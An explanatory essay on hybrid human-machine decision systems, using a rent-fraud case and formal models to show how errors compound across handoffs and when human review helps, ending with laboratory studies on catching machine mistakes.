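# Hybrid human-machine decision systems: how errors compound, how information is lost, and what human review can do

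## What a hybrid decision system is and how it can fail

In a hybrid decision system, a machine and a person both contribute to one decision. A doctor, for example, reads a scan with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. A pilot flies part of a route by hand and leaves the rest to the autopilot. A welfare office ranks claims by computer and has its staff decide which payments to stop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law treats such systems, cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some human oversight or involvement when an algorithm helps to decide.

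Hybrid systems are appealing because software is fast and consistent, people can notice that a case is odd, and each might catch the other's mistakes. But the combination can also keep the weaknesses of both and add errors of its own. Many of these new errors arise at handoffs, the points where information or control passes between person and machine.

### One claim, from form to file

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. She works irregular shifts in a café, and her brother sleeps on her sofa some weeks. A caseworker types her answers into a form with one box for monthly income and one for the number of adults in the household. The caseworker has to average her income and either count her brother as a resident or leave him out. This first handoff, from person to machine, loses details that later steps can't recover unless somebody asks her again.

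Software then computes a fraud score from 0 to 100. It cannot observe fraud, so it uses proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the thing of interest. Crootof and colleagues point out that such calculations use proxies in both the inputs and the definition of the outcome. Here the outcome might be "an investigator once recorded fraud", which includes investigators' mistakes and omits any fraud they missed. Past data also come mostly from ordinary households, so the score is likely to be least reliable for unusual ones like this claimant's.

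Even a good score misleads when fraud is rare. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* that if the thing sought is rarer than the test's false alarms, wrong flags outnumber right ones, however accurate the test. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three in four flagged claims come from people who did nothing wrong.

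The second handoff runs from machine to person. The woman's score of 83 appears on screen as a red banner reading "high risk". The banner does not show the three-in-four figure, or that the brother on the sofa accounts for most of the score. The reviewer, the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it, has to form a judgment with the banner in view, so that judgment may not be independent. Zerilli and colleagues relay an account by the writer Virginia Eubanks of child-welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who felt tempted to move their own estimates of risk towards the software's. Her account is an observer's report and does not measure how far the estimates moved, but it shows how a reviewer can end up repeating the software's judgment instead of giving a second opinion.

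The third handoff, from person back to machine, happens when the reviewer acts on her decision. She wants to telephone the claimant first, but the screen offers only "suspend" and "release". She clicks "suspend", and the payment software stops the rent money that night.

Finally, the result becomes training data for the next version of the software. If the claimant misses the deadline for an appeal, her file may read "fraud confirmed". That entry combines the caseworker's simplification, the software's error and the reviewer's click, but it looks like a fact. Nobody investigates the claims that scored low, so the 40 fraudulent ones among them are recorded as honest. Training on these records is one way to get correlated errors, which are mistakes that person and machine tend to make on the same cases, so that neither catches the other's.

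### Approving each case, or watching many

The reviewer in this story decides every flagged claim herself. The office could instead let the software suspend payments automatically while a supervisor watches the totals and steps in if something looks wrong. Writers often call the reviewer "in the loop" and the supervisor "on the loop", and they say people are "off the loop" when nobody is involved. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count the supervisor as "in the loop" too. They also include people who have no real power to change anything, because lawmakers often put such people in the loop.

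This distinction helps in tracing failures. The main danger for someone who approves each case is rubber-stamping, or approving the output without examining it. The supervisor, by contrast, sees individual cases only when something, often the software itself, draws her attention to them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a technical paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, discusses this arrangement. A law firm's summary of the paper, Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), lists as one of the myths that systems reliably hand control to people in unusual situations. Most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits. The software may therefore process an unusual claim with a high confidence score and never refer it to the supervisor.

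A heavy workload can turn reviewers who approve each decision into monitors, even if their job description doesn't change. If five reviewers must clear 2,000 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, each has 72 seconds per claim. They still officially approve every decision, but in practice they monitor the claims and occasionally intervene.

### Why people expect the best of both

The expectation has a respectable origin. In 1951 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts advised American aviation authorities on how to divide air-traffic control between people and equipment. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up what engineers now call the Fitts list:

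| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
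| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

The list can be used to assign each task to whichever side is better at it, but the accompanying text says that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. The fraud score supports that caution, because it draws a general rule from masses of past cases. This is inductive reasoning, which the list put in the human column. The text also describes people as poor monitors. It places an automatic system watched by a human, such as office software overseen by a clerk, among the worst work situations for keeping anyone alert, and proposes that as a rule machines should monitor people.

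In *The New Laws of Robotics*, a 2020 proposal for governing AI, the law professor Frank Pasquale makes it his first rule that AI systems should complement professionals and not replace them. His case rests partly on results. Crootof and colleagues quote his claim that machines that augment human abilities give better service and outcomes than either people or machines working alone. He also values fulfilling work for its own sake, and he told the magazine *Commonweal* that professions, at their best, give workers a share of the control over a field that would otherwise belong to capital or politicians. Experiments can test the claim about results, but they can't settle the argument about power, which would still hold even if involving professionals made decisions slightly worse.

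### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues accept that people and machines have different strengths, but they argue that it is a mistake to assume each will perform in a combined system as it did alone. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". A policymaker falls into it by seeing that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and adding a person to the process because people handle them well.

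A hybrid system usually doesn't keep the strengths of both people and machines, because each changes the conditions under which the other works. People can slow down a fast system, and their biases can make its decisions less consistent. The machine's speed and rigidity can deprive people of the time and context they need to judge well. For example, people are good at dealing with unexpected debris on a road, but not in the last second before a crash. US regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

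The rent claim shows a slower version. A caseworker who used to interview claimants knew things that no form recorded, and this knowledge is the "judgment" in the Fitts list. If she reviews a queue of red banners instead, she is still called a caseworker but no longer does the interviews that built her judgment. The caseworkers who fill in the forms may also change what they record. Once they learn that a second adult raises the score, some will stop recording evidence of one, such as a sofa.

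None of this proves that hybrid systems must perform poorly. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, and they mention that for a time teams of chess players with computers beat both unaided humans and unaided programs. They establish that nobody can infer the quality of a hybrid system from the qualities of its parts.

### Relying too much and too little

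Research on reviewers often describes two habits, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that this bias leads to two kinds of mistake when the machine is imperfect. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer suspends an honest claimant because the banner is red. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer passes a plainly forged payslip because no banner appeared. Complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it seems to work. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it.

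Some omissions result from which cases reviewers are sent, not from their habits of mind. If the office sends its reviewers only the flagged claims, they can't catch the forged payslip in an unflagged claim, however alert or well trained they are.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, an article for the research laboratory of the French data protection authority, describes it as rejecting a system's suggestions on principle. He gives both this and blind acceptance as reasons why human intervention can make results worse. Suppose reviewers override the software's output in 3% of cases. They may be rubber-stamping a bad system, or they may be sensibly deferring to a good one and making 3% of its decisions worse out of distrust. The override rate alone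 can't show which, so someone has to check which decisions were right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) traced much of the trouble to the job itself, although both habits sound like failings of individual reviewers. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that tends to include the hardest. In practice, the operator must monitor the system and take over when it fails.

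Operators need skill to take over from an automatic controller, and they lose that skill without practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average despite having had less practice than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators,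 which the next generation would not have.

Monitoring is just as hard, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. A more basic, logical difficulty is that the owners ask the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though they installed it because it decides better than the operator. When the two disagree, it is unclear which should prevail. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". One of her remedies was to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Where that was impossible, they needed practice on a simulator, so the most successful automation might require the most spending on training.

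Zerilli and colleagues apply these ideas to software that helps with decisions about people. They separate four difficulties: people cannot follow what the system does (capacity), cannot stay watchful (attention), come to assume that it is infallible (attitude), and lose their skills (currency). The supervisor watching totals has all four. The reviewer with a full queue has plenty to look at, so the half-hour limit on vigilance applies less well to her. Loss of skill is a closer fit, because a new reviewer may never learn what an ordinary honest claim looks like if software clears every easy one.

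The "impossible task" becomes more feasible when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Bainbridge had in mind a computer that used more information than the operator and left no time for checking. A reviewer who can phone the claimant and ask about the brother may be right to overrule the software in this case, even if she is the worse judge on average.

### Two tests of success

An agency can measure whether such a reviewer helps by checking whether the person and the software together decide more cases correctly than the software alone, and at least as many as the person alone. Suppose that out of 100 claims, a person working alone decides 80 correctly, the software alone 88, and the two together 84. The agency can truthfully report that the software improved its staff's decisions, but it would have made fewer mistakes by using the software alone. If the person instead decides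 88 correctly and the software 80, the same combined score of 84 is better than the software's, but the agency would have made fewer mistakes without the software.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that the person and machine together outperform the person alone. Synergy means that they outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. Pasquale's claim about outcomes amounts to a claim of synergy. People who want to show that a tool works tend to report augmentation, which is easier to achieve than synergy when the machine is better than the person. The same researchers' latest pooling of experiments, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found augmentation on average but no synergy.

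Both tests need an agreed measure of success, and the number of correct decisions is seldom the right one. Stopping rent payments for an honest tenant is a different mistake from paying a fraudulent claim, and an office that counts them equally is making a choice about whose losses matter. Accuracy is also only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, and correcting mistakes is one of them. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still give the claimant a person to argue with. An agency that keeps a reviewer for that reason should say so and give her enough time to listen.

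## Formal models of combined errors and lost information

Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on the rule that combines her opinion with the machine's. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are bad (fraudulent claims, say, or scans that show a tumour). The machine catches 90% of the bad cases, and a person working alone catches 80%. Each wrongly flags 10% of the good cases. Their errors are independent, so the person is as likely to catch a bad case that the machine missed as one that it caught, and as likely to flag a good case wrongly whether or not the machine did.

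An organisation could act on a case if either of them flags it. A bad case then gets through only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the organisation misses 2 of the 100 bad cases. A good case avoids a flag only if both clear it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other 19% of the 900 good cases, or 171, are wrongly flagged.

Alternatively, the organisation could act only if the person confirms a machine flag. It then catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the bad cases and wrongly acts on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the good ones.

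| Rule | Bad cases missed | Good cases wrongly flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Person alone | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Act if either flags | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Act only if the person confirms a machine flag | 28 | 9 | 37 |

The rent office uses the confirmation rule, so reviewers see only flagged claims. This rule catches fewer bad cases than the machine or the person would alone, and it lets through almost three times as many as the unaided machine. It still passes the test for synergy because it makes the fewest mistakes in total.

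The best rule depends on how much more harm a miss does than a wrong flag. Confirmation is best if a miss does less than 4.5 times as much harm, and acting on either flag is best if it does more than about ten times as much. In between, using the machine alone is best. At seven to one, for example, the machine alone results in 160 units of harm, the either-flag rule 185 and the confirmation rule 205. Adding a competent person under a fixed rule can therefore increase harm, even when her errors are independent of the machine's.

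### When both miss the same cases

Independence is a strong assumption. A person and a machine that read the same form are both likely to miss a fraud that the form conceals. If the person catches only 20% of the ten bad cases that the machine misses, she catches two instead of eight. The either-flag rule then misses eight bad cases, four times as many as it would if their errors were independent.

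Her overall record can stay the same. If she catches 78 of the 90 bad cases that the machine caught and 2 of the 10 it missed, she still catches 80 of the 100, so testing her separately from the machine would not reveal the problem.

The confirmation rule does slightly better with this correlation, because it now catches 78 bad cases instead of 72. It does worse when the false alarms coincide. If the person wrongly flags half of the good cases that the machine wrongly flagged, the rule lets through 45 wrong flags instead of 9. An organisation that wants a second opinion to correct one kind of error, whether misses or false alarms, should therefore worry about the person and the machine sharing errors of that kind.

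### An operator with an alarm

Both rules assume that the person gives the same yes or no whatever the machine does, but a real reviewer can be more suspicious of a case after an alarm. Robinson and Sorkin modeled this behavior in 1985 with the contingent criterion model. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the usual account of how people work with a yes-or-no aid. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the same kind of analysis to flight decks and control rooms.

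The model uses signal detection theory. The strength of the evidence an observer gets from each case follows one bell curve for good cases and another, with a higher average, for bad cases. The curves overlap, so no cutoff separates good cases from bad ones perfectly. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, the machine has a d′ of about 2.56 and the person about 2.12. Moving the cutoff to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, but doesn't change d′.

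In Robinson and Sorkin's model, the machine decides first, and the operator lowers her cutoff after an alarm and raises it after silence. A technical supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives the optimal cutoffs when misses and false alarms count equally. The operator calculates β, the odds that the case is good given what the machine did, and places her cutoff ln β ÷ d′ above the midpoint between the two curves.

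In the example, the machine flags 180 cases, of which 90 are bad, so β is 1 and the cutoff sits at the midpoint. It clears 820, of which only 10 are bad, so β is 81 and the cutoff rises by about 2.07 standard deviations. An operator who adjusts the cutoff this way misses about 21 bad cases and wrongly flags about 14 good ones, for a total of about 35 mistakes, compared with 37 under the confirmation rule.

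The benefit is much larger when a miss does more harm. If one miss is as harmful as nine wrong flags, both cutoffs move down, and the operator misses about 7 bad cases and wrongly flags about 59 good ones, compared with 10 and 90 for the machine alone. Neither fixed rule can reduce both kinds of error below the machine's levels.

These figures assume that the bell curves have equal width, that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's once the truth is fixed, and that the operator knows how often an alarm or a silence is right. Bartlett and McCarley report that people in earlier experiments moved their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. They add that this movement only weakly supports the model, because anyone who tends to agree with the machine, for whatever reason, will appear to have moved their cutoff.

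### What a handoff can lose

The machine in this model has graded evidence but gives the operator only an alarm or silence. If it shared the evidence, an ideal operator could reach a sensitivity of √(2.56² + 2.12²), or about 3.33. With only the yes-or-no signal, her maximum sensitivity is about 3.07, according to an approximation from Meyer and Kuchar that the supplement reproduces.

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on every handoff of this kind. Let Y be the truth about a case, X the file and M the message on the reviewer's screen. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount by which reading X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits. If the message depends on the truth only through the file, then

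I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X).

Nobody can learn more about a case from a processed version of the file than from the file itself. The same holds at each later step, so a chain from interview to form to score to banner can keep or lose information but cannot add any. It loses none only if each message keeps everything in the previous one that bears on the truth.

The inequality applies only when the reviewer has no source outside the chain. A reviewer who telephones the claimant has such a source, and the message and the call together may contain more information than the file did. The inequality also does not account for the effort of reading. A one-line summary never contains more information than the 300-page file it summarizes, but a reviewer with 72 seconds may learn more from the summary.

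Replacing a risk score with a label can remove information that a reviewer needs. Suppose a reviewer should act when the risk that a case is bad is above 50%, and the screen shows risks of 41% and 69% both as "medium". If the two risks are equally common, 55% of medium cases are bad, so a reviewer who sees only the label should act on all of them. In 200 such cases, she would make 90 mistakes by acting on 59 good cases from the lower-risk group and 31 from the higher-risk group. If she could see the numbers, she would act only on the higher-risk group and make 72 mistakes, missing 41 bad cases and acting on 31 good ones.

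If three quarters of the medium cases were 41% cases, the average would be 48%. The reviewer should then act on none of them, and the 69% cases would go unaddressed. The best response to a label depends on the mix of cases behind it, which the label doesn't show.

The number of bits a label discards is a poor guide to how many extra mistakes it causes. In the equal mix, the label discards only about 0.06 bits per case but causes 18 extra mistakes. A label that grouped risks of 51% and 99% together would discard about 0.27 bits per case but cause no extra mistakes, because acting is the right decision at both risks.

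### What a second opinion is worth

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures information by its effect on decisions. Its benchmark is an ideal user who knows how often each combination of signals and outcomes occurs and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If R(V) is this user's average payoff with signal V, the value of V is R(V) − R(no signal). The value V adds to an agent's existing decisions D is R(D and V) − R(D).

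In the 1,000 cases, if each mistake counts as one point, neither signal has any value on this measure alone, but the two together do. With no signal, the ideal user acts on nothing and makes 100 mistakes, all of them misses. The machine's flags don't help, because half of the flagged cases are good, so acting on them prevents 90 mistakes and causes 90. Acting on the person's flags would prevent 80 mistakes and cause 90, so the ideal user would ignore them. But 72 of the 81 cases that both flag are bad, and acting on those alone cuts the total to 37 mistakes. Adding either signal to the other therefore prevents 63 mistakes.

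Guo and colleagues estimate these quantities from records. In chest X-ray data, they found that radiologists' reports and image-reading models each contained useful information that the other lacked. Their method uses the ideal user's performance as an upper limit, without assuming that real people reach it. The gap between a team's performance and that limit shows how much information the team leaves unused. In data on detecting faked videos, people advised by a machine captured about 30% of the attainable value, while the machine's predictions alone captured about 65%.

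The method needs the true outcome of each case, however, and the rent office lacks it for the claims that it never investigated.

### The same evidence counted twice

Two flags give more information than one only if they rest on different evidence. Suppose the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The payslip has an oddity that is four times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4:4, a probability of 50%.

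Now suppose that the machine flags the claim because of the same payslip that the reviewer has noticed. The flag adds no evidence, so the correct estimate of the risk is still 50%. If she counts the payslip and the flag as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 twice, gets 16:4 and believes the risk is 80%.

The error can be far larger when the bad cases are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag puts the probability of disease at 6.5%, and two independent flags put it at 83.1%. If the machine only repeats the doctor's evidence, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

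Amin and colleagues used a model to find when this double counting outweighs the machine's help. In the model, a person and a machine each average a set of equally good clues about an unknown number, and some clues are in both sets. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable she and the machine are but treats their errors as independent.

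When a person already has less than half of the machine's clues, its advice always improves her estimate. When she has more than half, a weak machine's advice makes her estimate worse, and only a strong enough machine improves it. The table applies the formulas to a person who has 30 clues and background knowledge worth another 30. In every row, she already has two thirds of the machine's clues.

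| Machine's clues | Clues shared | Error, person alone | Error, machine alone | Error, person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 36 | 24 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 |

(The errors are average squared errors, so lower is better.)

When the machine has 15 clues, it makes her judgments slightly worse, even though five of those clues are new to her. When it has 30, the pair does better than either member alone. When it has 36, the machine alone does best, even though she has six clues it lacks, because her double counting of the clues they share hurts accuracy more than those six help. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, the machine could never make her judgments worse, and the pair would beat the machine in all three rows.

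The paper concludes that as machines improve but people get no better at using them, leaving the decision to the machine eventually becomes best. In the model, this follows only if the machine has access to enough clues. If the important clues are available only in a conversation or at a bedside, the machine may never reach the point where it should decide alone.

### When the pair can beat both members

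Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when synergy, which they call complementarity, is possible. They divide cases into types and give the person alone and the machine alone an average error rate on each type. They assume that when the person uses the machine, her error rate on each type depends only on those two rates and always lies between them.

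Under these assumptions, synergy is provably impossible if neither party's error varies from type to type, if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person always gives the machine's advice the same weight. To achieve synergy, the person has to rely more on the machine for the types where it is better and more on her own judgment for the types where she is better.

Their medical example has two equally common types of patient. Error is the number of grades by which a prediction of disease severity is off.

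| | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second type | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the machine's average error is lower than the person's, the pair beats the machine exactly when the covariance between the weight on the person and the machine's error minus hers is larger than the average weight on her times the gap between their average errors. The covariance is positive when she tends to get more weight in the cases where she does better relative to the machine. Here the covariance is 0.175 and the product is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the pair's average error is 0.05 lower than the machine's.

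The weights given to the human and the machine matter as much as their errors. In another example, a doctor relies mostly on whichever is less accurate for each kind of case, herself or the machine. The pair's average error is then 0.79, worse than the doctor's 0.75 alone.

Donahue and colleagues also show that synergy is still possible when the human and the machine find the same type of patient harder, provided that their relative strengths differ enough between types. Blurry scans, which are hard for everyone, therefore need not prevent synergy. But this result concerns error rates for whole types, and missing the same individual cases still harms the combined system.

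Synergy also raises a fairness concern, because under the model's assumptions a human-machine pair that achieves it always does no better than the unaided person on at least one type of case. For patients of the second type, the average error rises from 0.35 without the machine to 0.46 with it.

The 1,000-case example falls outside the theorem because it violates the second assumption, that the combined error lies between the person's and the machine's. The machine is better than the person on bad cases and equal to her on good ones, yet the confirmation rule makes fewer mistakes than either. It wrongly flags 1% of good cases, while each party alone wrongly flags 10%. Donahue and colleagues' theorem covers a reviewer who chooses or compromises between two answers, but not one who combines two weak, independent indications into a strong one.

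Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, drop the assumption about in-between errors and reach another discouraging result. In their model, a person and a machine each state the probability that a case is bad. Both are calibrated, meaning that of the cases either one rates at 80%, 80% turn out to be bad. A fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following the more confident of the two, then turns them into a yes or a no.

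A small set of claims, built by their method, shows what can go wrong.

| Number of claims | Truth | Machine's risk | Person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | honest | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | fraudulent | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | fraudulent | 100% | 40% |

In this example of 17 claims, the machine and the person are both calibrated. The machine rates 15 claims at 80%, and 12 of those are fraudulent. The person rates five at 40%, and two of those are fraudulent. Three honest claims are in both groups. Their average rating is 60% and the machine is more confident than the person, so averaging the ratings and following the more confident party both wrongly flag them as fraudulent. Each rule gets 14 of the 17 claims right, the same as the machine alone, while the person alone gets 15. If 17 more claims are added with the machine and the person swapping roles, each alone gets 29 of the 34 right, while each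 rule gets 28.

More generally, the theorem shows that a rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate party, whatever the cases are like, must in effect always follow the same party. It can follow the other party only when that party is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even 95% is not enough, because a forecast that is calibrated overall may be badly off in the cases where the two parties disagree. Peng and colleagues use this exception to suggest a modest design in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

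This result concerns guarantees and doesn't show how often combinations fail in practice. It covers yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of correct answers. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, plain averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. Extra knowledge also removes the obstacle. In the 34 claims, ratings of 80% and 40% always go with an honest claim, and anyone who knew that would get every claim right. Peng and colleagues conclude that designers need either independent errors, which they usually can't ensure, or data on how the two parties' judgments and the outcomes occur together.

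### Reviewers as oracles

In all these models, the person has one opinion and one chance to use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies systems by what the person can change. It treats the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine altogether doesn't count as an output.

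In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real question. It computes a total function by itself, and the person can only let it finish or stop it, as when a route planner offers one route to accept or refuse. In an *endpoint action*, the machine does its work, asks one real question and gives the answer as its output, which is a many-one reduction. An example is a planner that lists several routes for the driver to choose from. In an *involved interaction*, the machine may ask any number of real questions and compute further after each, which is a Turing reduction. For example, a planner might ask why the driver is travelling and might then suggest the train.

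In the rent office, a supervisor who can only halt the run is a trivial monitor. A reviewer who chooses between "suspend" and "release" takes an endpoint action. If she could correct the household record, have the claim scored again and repeat this as often as necessary, she would be in an involved interaction. Under this classification, her involvement is a sham if the system ignores her answers, because its requests for her view don't count as real questions, however often they are repeated.

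Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and reliability, because a system that can consult the same person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that consults her once. It is also less predictable, since every real question adds a branch to the paths the computation could take.

The mathematics supports the claim about which problems the system can solve, but doesn't show that the system will make fewer mistakes on any one of them. An oracle answers instantly and never tires, unlike a human reviewer. In the theory, 20 yes-or-no questions are equivalent to a single choice among 2²⁰ combinations of answers, but no reviewer could read a list of more than a million options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that "humans do not behave like abstract oracles".

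### Where the reviewer's 80% comes from

Every calculation so far has taken the person's abilities as given. Her 80% catch rate came from a test in which she worked alone, so applying it to a hybrid system risks the MABA-MABA trap. The equations work with any catch rate, including one that depends on the machine's output, but we can't use them to predict the rate for a tired clerk with a long queue, or to tell whether she fears being blamed for releasing a claim that the machine flagged. We can learn this only by observing reviewers at work.

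The share of the machine's misses that the person catches is the most important number and among the hardest to observe. The either-flag rule misses 2 bad cases if the person catches 80% of the machine's misses, and 8 if the person catches 20%. To measure this share, an organisation needs to know the truth about cases that the machine cleared. In the example, the machine cleared 820 cases, of which 10 are bad. A random audit of 100 of these would find one or two bad cases, far too few to tell whether the reviewer catches most of the machine's misses or hardly any.

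## Laboratory experiments on catching the machine's mistakes

Experimenters measure how many of a machine's mistakes people catch by planting the mistakes themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in a flight-simulator study published in 1999. Students watched the gauges in a simple cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it missed the problem more often (an error of omission) than students who had only the gauges. Many students also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them (an error of commission).

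Later experimenters have kept the basic plan. They choose cases with known answers, decide which ones the machine will get wrong, and watch what people do.

### The average of 106 experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons in all.

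The experiments scored performance in different ways, from the share of images classified correctly to the error in a predicted house price. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. In the table, a positive g means the person and machine together did better than the baseline.

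| Baseline | Experiments | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and machine | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and machine | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and machine | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of person and machine | Machine stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
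| Better of person and machine | Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people working with a machine did better than people working alone (augmentation), but the combinations did not do better than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy). If scores follow a bell curve, the augmentation effect of g = 0.64 means that the average person with a machine did better than about 74% of people without one.

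Results varied widely around the average for synergy. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation between comparisons came from real differences between the experiments, and the rest from chance. The clearest pattern was that the combination beat both the person and the machine when the person alone was stronger, but performed between them when the machine alone was stronger.

One of the pooled studies illustrates this by using the same screen, participant pool and machine accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This fits Donahue and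 colleagues' condition for synergy, that the person must give her own view more weight where she is the better judge. But Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion remains a hypothesis, because the two tasks differ in other ways besides how good people are at them.

Organisations usually install a machine because they expect it to outperform their staff, and that is the situation in which human-machine combinations did worse than the machine alone.

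Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, look more promising than decision tasks, in which people choose from fixed options. The estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and its interval includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations of the machine's output, displays of its confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference on average.

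All these scores mix cases in which the machine was right with cases in which it was wrong. A person who always follows a good machine scores high without catching a single mistake, so testing whether people catch mistakes requires a different kind of experiment.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, separated the two kinds of case. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five.

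In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short, confident rationale.

People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was primed to be right and 32% when it was primed to be wrong. They opened it for about half of the puzzles. Assuming it had no effect on the puzzles people attempted without opening it, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 when it was wrong.

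The 27-point drop is a better estimate of the damage than the figure Shaw and Nave emphasise, which is that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 80% of the time. Some of them would have given that answer anyway, because it is the one that tempts people who work alone. Overall, people still solved slightly more puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than without one, about 51% instead of 46%.

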